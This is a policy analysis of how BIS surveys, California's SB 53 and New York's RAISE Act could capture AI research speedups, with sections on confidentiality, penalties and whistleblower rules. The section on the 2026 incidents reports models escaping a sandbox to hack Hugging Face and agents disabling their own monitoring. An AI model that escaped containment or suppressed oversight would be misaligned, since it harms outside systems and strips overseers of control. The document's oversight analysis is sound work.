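### How quickly BIS would have known, and what it could have demanded

Quarterly reporting is frequent enough to track a speedup, though with a delay. Suppose agents took over a large part of a company's experiments in mid-January, just after the company had sent its 15 January notice. The next notice would have been due on 15 April, and the company's answers 30 days after BIS sent its questions, so BIS could have waited until mid-May or later for the details. This lag of about four months is similar to the one between Anthropic's possible crossing of its early-warning threshold and METR's publication. Unlike METR's study, the BIS reports would have continued, and quarterly answers would have provided two or three data points during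 the rise in Anthropic's code output between late 2025 and mid-2026.

Follow-up was the scheme's greatest strength. BIS could have required an answer within 7 days and issued a subpoena if none came, and METR could do neither. Under its survey rules, BIS also treats a response as non-compliant if it gives only aggregate information where the survey asked for specifics, and it can send incomplete answers back. On the speedup, Anthropic's public risk report said only "not yet by a factor of 2", which would not have satisfied a question that asked for the estimate and its range.

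Checking whether the answers were true is harder. Section 705 allows the government to inspect books, records and property and to take sworn testimony, so an inspector could in principle have looked at staffing records or samples of agent logs. It is debatable whether inspecting "property" would include running tests on a company's unreleased model. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of this size. The possible prison sentence probably matters more, because it would fall on a named person.

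### Whether the AI Safety Institute saw the answers

The companies had to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose staff know how to survey an industry. BIS lists the armed services, Congress and industry associations as customers for the resulting studies. It isn't an evaluator in the sense used here, and the government's technical evaluator was the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in another part of the Commerce Department.

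There is no public sign that the survey answers reached the Institute. Under the proposed rule, BIS receives notices and asks questions, and the Institute has no role. In October 2024 the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers, but for voluntary testing before and after release. BIS therefore had the legal power to demand information and the Institute had the expertise to understand it, but there was no published arrangement for passing the answers between them.

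Confidentiality rules might have kept BIS from sharing the answers with colleagues in the same department. Section 705(d) prohibits publishing or disclosing this information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence, and the Under Secretary who runs BIS makes that decision on the President's behalf. Anyone who wilfully breaks the prohibition risks a fine or a year in prison. Sharing within the department may not count as disclosure, and BIS does work with other agencies on its studies, but a cautious official would have wanted a written decision first.

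The same confidentiality would have helped BIS get the information. If a company had given BIS the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, a criminal law would have protected that evidence from publication.

### Objections to the rule

The number of operations used in training is a crude way to identify the models that matter. BIS acknowledged that its threshold of 10^26 operations was above all or virtually all models in use at the time. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by about 3-fold a year on the lowest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues gathered. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2024 would have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and its developer wouldn't have had to report it. BIS replied that the order told the department to update the thresholds as the technology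 changed, and it invited comments on them. The fixed threshold matters less for detecting research speedups, because the companies with the best internal models generally also do the largest training runs. California later used the same threshold in its own law.

The trade publication CIO Dive reports that when Trump withdrew the requirement to submit safety tests, he called it overly burdensome and harmful to AI innovation. BIS had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or roughly two weeks of one person's time per quarter. This seems small for companies of this size, although BIS made the estimate before anyone had filed a quarterly report. Useful questions about research speedups would have added to the work. METR's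 assessment of Anthropic took METR alone about 1,100 hours, or two and a half full-time people for about eleven weeks.

A more basic objection is that a law about war production is the wrong tool. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention by repeatedly stretching the meaning of national defence. Grabow mainly criticises subsidies, and demanding information is a much milder use of the Act than directing a company's contracts or money, but the point about stretching also applies to the AI rule. BIS's argument is convincing for questions about whether defence contractors can rely on a model. It is weaker for collecting the results of tests on whether a model helps terrorists make biological weapons, which BIS justifies on the ground that the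 results would show whether the defence industry needed investment.

It is also unclear how far the power to carry out "industry studies" supports quarterly reports with no end date. BIS could answer that section 705 separately allows the President to "require such reports" as he thinks necessary, and that an industry changing this fast needs continuous study. That answer is reasonable, but the scheme ended before a court had to rule on it.

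### What the revocation ended

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the rescinding order as Executive Order 14148. The rescission ended the instruction to collect reports from AI developers and cluster owners, which removed the reason for the proposed rule.

BIS appears never to have finalised that rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, a month after the comment period closed. The AI provisions would have become section 702.7 of the survey regulations, but the undated copy on BIS's website stops at 702.6. The quarterly duty therefore never took effect, and the only reports BIS is known to have collected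 are the answers to the pilot survey.

A single set of answers can't show a speedup, because a speedup is a change over time. Early 2024 would have been a good starting point. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, two months after BIS sent out its survey. If the rule had taken effect by mid-January 2025 and stayed in force, companies would have sent eight quarterly notices by October 2026, and the government might have had its own record of how computing power grew at every leading developer while AI took over more of the research.

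The revocation ended the instruction to use Defense Production Act powers on AI. It left in place the Act itself, BIS's general rules for surveys, and the 2012 order that delegates powers under the Act. The Congressional Research Service still treated that order as current in August 2026.

### Whether a president could use section 705 again

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and section 705 isn't among the four exempt sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Section 705's authority ran out at the end of September 2025, and Congress restored it that November until 30 January 2026. The annual defence act then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the report's 2026 update.

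On 2 September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap spending act that runs to 11 December. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions extensions for a broad range of programmes but doesn't name the Defense Production Act. The August draft of the extensions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the Defense Production Act's end date to 11 December 2026. Unless Congress dropped that clause from the final text, section 705 is in force on 5 December 2026 and has six days left. BIS is still planning surveys. In November, Newsroom America carried a notice that BIS and the Department of War would question about 500 manufacturing entities about 3D printing and similar methods.

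Congress will probably renew the Act, perhaps after another lapse. It has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

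While section 705 is in force, BIS could probably survey AI developers again without a new law or regulation. It sent out the January 2024 survey before proposing any AI-specific rule. Its general rules require it to settle the survey's scope and purpose and to check that the government doesn't already have adequate data. It also needs a valid clearance number from the White House budget office, without which nobody can be penalised for ignoring the survey. A survey asking perhaps 15 companies about their headcount, how they divide computing power and how they use internal agents would fit this procedure quite well. For the answers to be useful to an evaluator, the Under Secretary would have to let CAISI read them and, ideally, help write the questions.

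The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. After Mythos Preview's abilities alarmed the White House, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes its cybersecurity provisions as expanding voluntary government oversight of advanced models, without requiring licensing or pre-release approval. Companies can therefore decline to show CAISI how fast their research is moving.

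## California's SB 53

California made some reports compulsory while the federal government was moving to voluntary arrangements. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required the largest AI developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from their own staff's use of their models. It is the closest thing now in force in the United States to the reporting scheme Trump ended in January 2025. Whether the reports would include a research speedup depends mostly on what each company decides to treat as a catastrophic risk.

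SB 53 is a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024 and convened a group of experts. Their final report of June 2025 became the basis for SB 53, also by Wiener. California Assembly staff analysed the new bill before its final amendments and described it as narrower than the vetoed one, with a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

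### Which developers it covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. BIS proposed the same threshold in 2024. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's law uses the same definitions.

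None of these definitions depends on releasing a model, so SB 53 does well on the coverage test for companies with large revenues. But because of the revenue condition, a start-up that spends billions of dollars on AI research and sells almost nothing could train the most capable model in the world without counting as "large". It would have to report serious incidents, and publish some basic facts if it released the model, but it would not have to tell the state anything about internal use. Such a company might automate its research unusually fast, since it has few customers competing for its computing power.

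### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which has several parts that must all be present. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

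- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Faster AI research isn't on this list, and nothing on the list resembles it. A speedup builds up over months, so it is hard to call an incident. It also injures nobody in itself, and a company that doubles its research pace will mostly welcome the change.

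A speedup could fall within the definition indirectly. The company's *use* of a frontier model can be the contribution to the harm, and the incident only has to involve "a frontier model", not necessarily the same one. Suppose a company uses its current model to build a much stronger successor in half the usual time, before it has developed adequate safeguards, and the successor then helps someone make a biological weapon that kills people. The company's use of the first model arguably contributed materially to the deaths. On this reading, a company should assess a large speedup as a possible cause of catastrophic risk. The reading fits the statute's wording, but a company's lawyers could reject it fairly easily, because the chain from faster research to a particular disaster is long and the risk has to be foreseeable.

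### What developers must publish or report

SB 53 creates four kinds of document, and only the internal-use summary is both confidential and regular.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Covers unreleased models? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Yes | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before deployment | No | The public |
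| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The deadline is shorter when people could soon be killed or badly hurt: the developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

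The safety framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. These include defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and reviewing safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The last topic, in section 22757.12(a)(10), is assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.

That last topic comes closest to research automation. To judge whether AI agents could escape oversight, a company has to know how much work they do, which systems they can reach and how often a person checks the results. An evaluator measuring a speedup would want much of the same information from agent logs. A careful assessment could contain useful evidence about research automation even if the company never considered the pace of its research.

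But a company only has to describe its approach, which may be minimal. It must then comply with the framework it publishes or face a penalty, so each specific promise adds to its legal exposure. A company that promised to measure its research speedup every quarter would break the law by skipping a quarter, while a company that made no such promise would not.

The transparency report is of less use. It is due when a developer deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Internal use doesn't count, and neither does giving the model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic polled its researchers about Mythos Preview, but their use of the model could not by itself have made a report due. Even after deployment, the report covers mostly basic facts such as the release date, supported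 languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can contain all of this, and the companies that publish system cards were already doing most of it.

### The internal-use summary

Section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from its internal use of frontier models.

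"Any assessment" means that the duty covers only assessments the company has made. A company that has assessed whether its use of AI in research poses a catastrophic risk must summarise what it found, but the state cannot require a company to make such an assessment. The framework is supposed to ensure that some assessment of internal use takes place, but the company writes it.

The word "summary" lets the company choose how much detail to give. Anthropic's public statement in August that its speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably qualify, but it would not give the Office of Emergency Services the estimate or the range behind it.

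A company that kept to the three-month schedule from January would have sent three summaries by the end of September 2026, which is often enough to show a trend. But the company can set another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the office in writing, and it doesn't need the office's approval. The statute doesn't define "reasonable", so a company could argue for sending a summary each time it completes a major risk assessment, which might mean twice a year or less.

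The summary would contain speedup data only if the company treated research automation as a catastrophic risk, assessed it, and chose to include the figures. Whether the company treats research automation as a catastrophic risk depends on its thresholds.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks "AI self-improvement" as one of three main categories of dangerous capability, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. The category has two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do research better than human scientists, or if it has produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this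 took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The "acceleration" level applies if using a model to speed up AI development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. The "automation" level applies if a model could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

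These definitions measure different things. OpenAI's High level concerns the help a researcher gets, and its Critical level can be met through the pace of overall progress. DeepMind's acceleration level also concerns overall progress but has no number, so DeepMind decides what "substantially" means. Its automation level concerns what a model could do, whether or not anyone has let it do so. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI.

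Redwood Research's constants allow a rough comparison of the levels that have numbers. If a capable assistant, as at OpenAI's High level, makes each researcher twice as productive, research speeds up by 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times, and overall progress by 2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3, or about 1.3 times. OpenAI's Critical level, at which overall progress is five times the 2024 pace, would require researchers to work about 34 times faster. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of overall progress, would require them to work about 5.3 times faster, so it falls between OpenAI's two widely separated levels. A company moving at METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace would probably be past High and far below Critical. Whether it had reached DeepMind's acceleration level would be a matter of opinion.

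If all three companies answered "below threshold", an evaluator could not compare the answers and might not learn which company was moving fastest. Companies can also revise these definitions, and SB 53 requires them only to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 doesn't necessarily apply to a threshold just because it appears in a company's safety policy. The company could say that it monitors research automation for its own reasons and that this isn't a catastrophic risk under the statute's definition. It could also keep its safety policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its speedup threshold, as a voluntary document. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking the framework it requires, so a promise in a voluntary policy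 is much harder for the state to enforce.

### Who can read the reports

Internal-use summaries and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters. This makes some sense for incidents, since the office runs an emergency reporting system and knows whom to call, but it is an odd recipient for a measurement of research productivity. The office has begun to hire people who know the field, though a few such hires don't make it an evaluator. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, notes that one of its writers has since joined the office.

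SB 53 makes it difficult to pass the summaries to CAISI, which would be the obvious remedy. Section 22757.13(e) allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It does not list internal-use summaries. A court would probably conclude that the Legislature left them out on purpose, because it listed the other two kinds of report.

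Section 22757.13(b)(2) supports the same reading. The office must limit access to reports related to internal use to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information". The provision doesn't specify whose personnel, so the office might be able to bring in a technical expert from CAISI to help it read a particular summary, on the theory that this person needs to know. But a cautious official would be unlikely to base a standing arrangement on that ambiguity, especially when the subsection on forwarding is so specific.

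The public won't see the summaries either, because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are incident and employee reports. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. No annual report covers the summaries, so there is no channel for giving policymakers even an aggregate figure, such as how many companies reported that their research had accelerated.

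Secrecy should make companies more candid, since the office cannot publish what they send. So far, though, it has also kept the information from the people who know how to use it.

### What the state can check

SB 53 gives California little power to check what it receives. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but the statute doesn't let it demand answers to questions, inspect records or test a model. A developer that learns more after filing an incident report "may" amend it. Under its proposed rule, BIS could have demanded clarification within seven days. If a developer reported in a summary that research had accelerated "somewhat," a California official could ask for details, but the developer wouldn't have to reply.

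SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This retention rule is useful because a record from 2026 would still exist in 2031, when someone might want to see how a company's research had sped up. However, SB 53 gives no agency a right to the full version on request. The redaction rule doesn't mention the internal-use summary, which isn't published, and a company can leave things out of a summary.

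The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a company as a large frontier developer, and a much smaller share of revenue at the companies that matter most here. A large developer faces the penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement. The ban on false statements covers materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It doesn't cover a misleading claim about how fast research is moving unless the claim also concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

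The lawsuit to collect a penalty may matter more than the money, since a suit can force a company to produce documents and answer questions under oath. But the Attorney General needs some reason to suspect a violation before suing, and a summary that leaves out the important figures doesn't provide one.

### What employees may disclose

Employees could supply part of what the summaries leave out. SB 53 added section 1107 and those following it to California's Labor Code, and they protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against such a person, or use a contract or policy to silence them, for disclosing information to four kinds of recipient:

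- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report on the channel to their officers and directors every quarter.

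If an employee can show that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must then meet the demanding standard of proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The employee can also ask a court for an immediate order, and the court must consider the chilling effect on colleagues.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The engineers who run the agents or the finance staff who allocate computing power may know best how fast research is moving, but neither group is obviously responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. They can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but that helps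 little if the company has broken no rule.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it seems to be "a federal authority" to which covered employees can report. A risk assessor who believed that a speedup was creating a specific and substantial danger could take the evidence directly to the government's own evaluator. The statute also expressly permits the Attorney General to forward employee reports to the federal government. Federal evaluators are therefore more likely to see speedup data from a worried employee than from the company's regular reports. Employee reports are a poor basis for measurement, however, because employees rarely speak up and have only partial information.

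Neither METR nor any other private evaluator is on the list of recipients. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

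The facts are in dispute, and SB 53 might not settle the matter whichever account is right. Safety researchers may well count as covered employees, depending on their duties. But if the disclosures went only to METR, the new sections do not protect them, however serious the information was. That would change if the three had also raised a qualifying danger with their managers and this had contributed to their dismissal, because the law covers disclosures to a person with authority over the employee.

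Companies have good reasons to control what information they release, but METR's work depends on staff who are willing to talk frankly. An employee who wants legal protection for sharing evidence of a speedup would have to take it to the state or federal government instead of a private evaluator like METR.

### The 2026 incidents

The first serious test of the reporting duties came from security incidents, which are much more visible than a speedup. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, OpenAI was testing two advanced models on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 with their usual safety restrictions reduced or disabled. The AI broke out of its sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking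 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Agents from Anthropic also left their test environments and attacked outside systems.

The state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The definition of a critical safety incident makes this easy to understand. It covers four events:

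1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

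Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic, so the first three do not apply. The fourth is closer because the models defeated a control, but breaking out through a software flaw isn't obviously deception, and the main victim was a company other than the developer. A developer could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

A later disclosure fits the fourth event better. Boone notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened outside a test, and the monitoring was OpenAI's own. A duty to report would still depend on whether the agents had used deception and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge both.

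Despite SB 53's gaps, the state could still act. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. On 16 November he sued the company, arguing that its practices are a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. SB 53 provides for neither remedy. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

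An AI breaking into another company didn't count as an incident, so a research speedup that spreads over a year and damages no servers certainly won't. That leaves the internal-use summary as the only regular route for reporting one. However, the events of July pushed California to rewrite its rules, and some of the proposed changes bear directly on research automation.

### Proposals to add research automation

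On 18 September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order covered external evaluation of models, independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks, a "kill switch" for emergencies, and wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). All of these would help an evaluator a little, but none would require a company to report how much of its research AI performs.

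*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report published on 10 November, takes a broader view. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and the report argues that public bodies must then verify what the companies tell them. So far the statute relies on companies much more than it provides for verification. The report urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement, which the report describes as AI fully automating AI research.

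A reporting duty that begins only at full automation would start late. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while people still directed the work, and such a duty would not have covered that increase.

The state's own recommendations, published on 18 November, go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among them transparency into automated AI research and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article, reports the most useful item for an evaluator, a requirement that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The package would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and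 extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

This would be a large improvement on the content test, but the total alone would not be enough. Suppose two companies each report that their research agents used 10^25 operations in a month. If the first company used 2 × 10^25 operations overall and the second used 10^27, agents took half of the first company's computing power and 1% of the second's. An evaluator would need a full monthly breakdown of computing use, along with staffing figures. The state would also have to define "automating AI development", because it is unclear whether the term covers an agent that writes code at a researcher's request.

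Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that voluntary evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies that give them access. The November package would reduce that pressure by having the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. But CAISI could still be unable to see the confidential reports unless the Legislature also changed the forwarding clause.

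On 7 December, the first day of the new session, lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium is in State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill. State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would do more for measurement, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that companies devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services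 would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) adds that the office could act when it finds that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. Its options would include restricting the use of AI to automate AI research and delaying the internal deployment of new models. The office would therefore have to judge how fast research was accelerating, which SB 53 does not currently require anyone to do.

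A split between safety and capabilities would not answer that question, because a company could report an unchanged split while research agents took over most of the work on both. The cap would be more useful, since enforcing a limit on the computing power devoted to self-improvement requires measuring that computing power. Becker says the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest. He has not said which they are, and picking them would require some measure of speed.

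The bill's fate is uncertain. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but that promise doesn't mention computing power. Companies will probably resist monthly publication most, because it would give competitors a record that Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive. A confidential version that could be shared with CAISI would be just as useful to an evaluator and much easier for companies to accept.

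## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires nearly the same documents as SB 53 from nearly the same companies. It shares a weakness with SB 53, because a developer has to report a research speedup only if it has chosen to assess the speedup as a catastrophic risk. But New York changed what can happen to a report after the state receives it, so a technical evaluator is more likely to see one there than in California. Illinois has gone further on verification and will require outside audits.

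### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the original bill in June 2025. On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the governor's draft replaced the original text with wording almost identical to SB 53. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

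The rewrite, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, was a chapter amendment, a second act that revises one the governor has just signed. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The old definition would probably have covered a start-up that does a lot of AI research but sells almost nothing. California's SB 53 misses such companies, so New York lost some coverage by copying it.

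New York and California now define frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in the same way. California decided that the Hugging Face hack fell below its reporting threshold, and New York would presumably have had to decide the same.

Unlike SB 53, New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. This hardly matters for a model on public sale, but it could matter for an unreleased one. The law doesn't cover a new model used only by staff in California on computers in Texas. If a researcher in a New York office logs in, the company is arguably operating the model partly in the state. The largest developers have staff in New York, so the gap is probably small, though a company could keep an unreleased model outside the law by denying those staff access.

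| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule other than every three months | The developer notifies the office | The office must agree |
| Officials who may read the summaries | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorised to know |
| Passing summaries to other governments | No provision | At the office's discretion |
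| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Legal protection for employees who report | Yes, for some safety staff | None in the RAISE Act |

### What New York can do with a summary

The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), keeps California's phrase "summary of any assessment", so a company still decides what to assess and how much detail to give. One difference is the schedule. A developer that wants to report twice a year instead of every three months must ask in writing, and the office can refuse. The power to refuse is useful because research speedups change quickly. The office could also use the request to bargain for more detail, although a developer could decline and report every quarter.

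Section 1422(5) of the RAISE Act lets the office forward both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". California's equivalent clause omits the summaries. New York's clause doesn't name CAISI, but a federal agency is plainly a governmental entity. The clause also doesn't limit sharing to American bodies, so the British AI Security Institute might qualify too. METR, a private nonprofit, would not. Most large developers will owe summaries to both states and will probably send much the same document to each, so New York could give CAISI information that California also holds but can't easily share.

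The office has wide discretion over whether to do this. The statute suggests that it weigh the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies, and the office may also consider trade secrets. It must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, but it need not consider sending them to a technical evaluator. CAISI can't demand a summary, so someone in Albany or Washington would have to suggest the arrangement.

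Companies may worry about leaks once a summary leaves the state. Section 1422 exempts forwarded reports from New York's public records law, but a state can't exempt a document from the federal Freedom of Information Act. CAISI would have to rely on the federal exemption for confidential commercial information, which should cover details such as a breakdown of computing power. New York's own exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. The clause protecting reports that the office keeps refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, but section 1422 requires the summaries. A journalist could argue that the summaries aren't covered. The trade-secret exemption in the state's records law would probably still protect the sensitive parts, but the legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

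From January 2028 the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report. California's annual reports cover incidents and employee complaints, while New York's can include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. The office could therefore tell legislators how many developers had reported faster research, if it could do so without exposing trade secrets. With so few companies registered, even an anonymous total might make those developers easy to identify.

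The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents has attracted the most attention from law firms, but it gives evaluators little evidence of research speedups, because a speedup is not an "incident" in New York, just as it is not in California. The 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation. The report must indicate whether internal use was involved, which might alert an official to an automated research system that had gone wrong.

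The office may also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal scheme, if one is created, as long as the developer sends New York a copy at the same time. This substitution applies only to incident reports, not to the internal-use summaries.

### The office that will read the reports

The office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. His experience is suited to setting up a reporting system, but an evaluator would also need people who can tell a real acceleration from a change in how a company counts its code.

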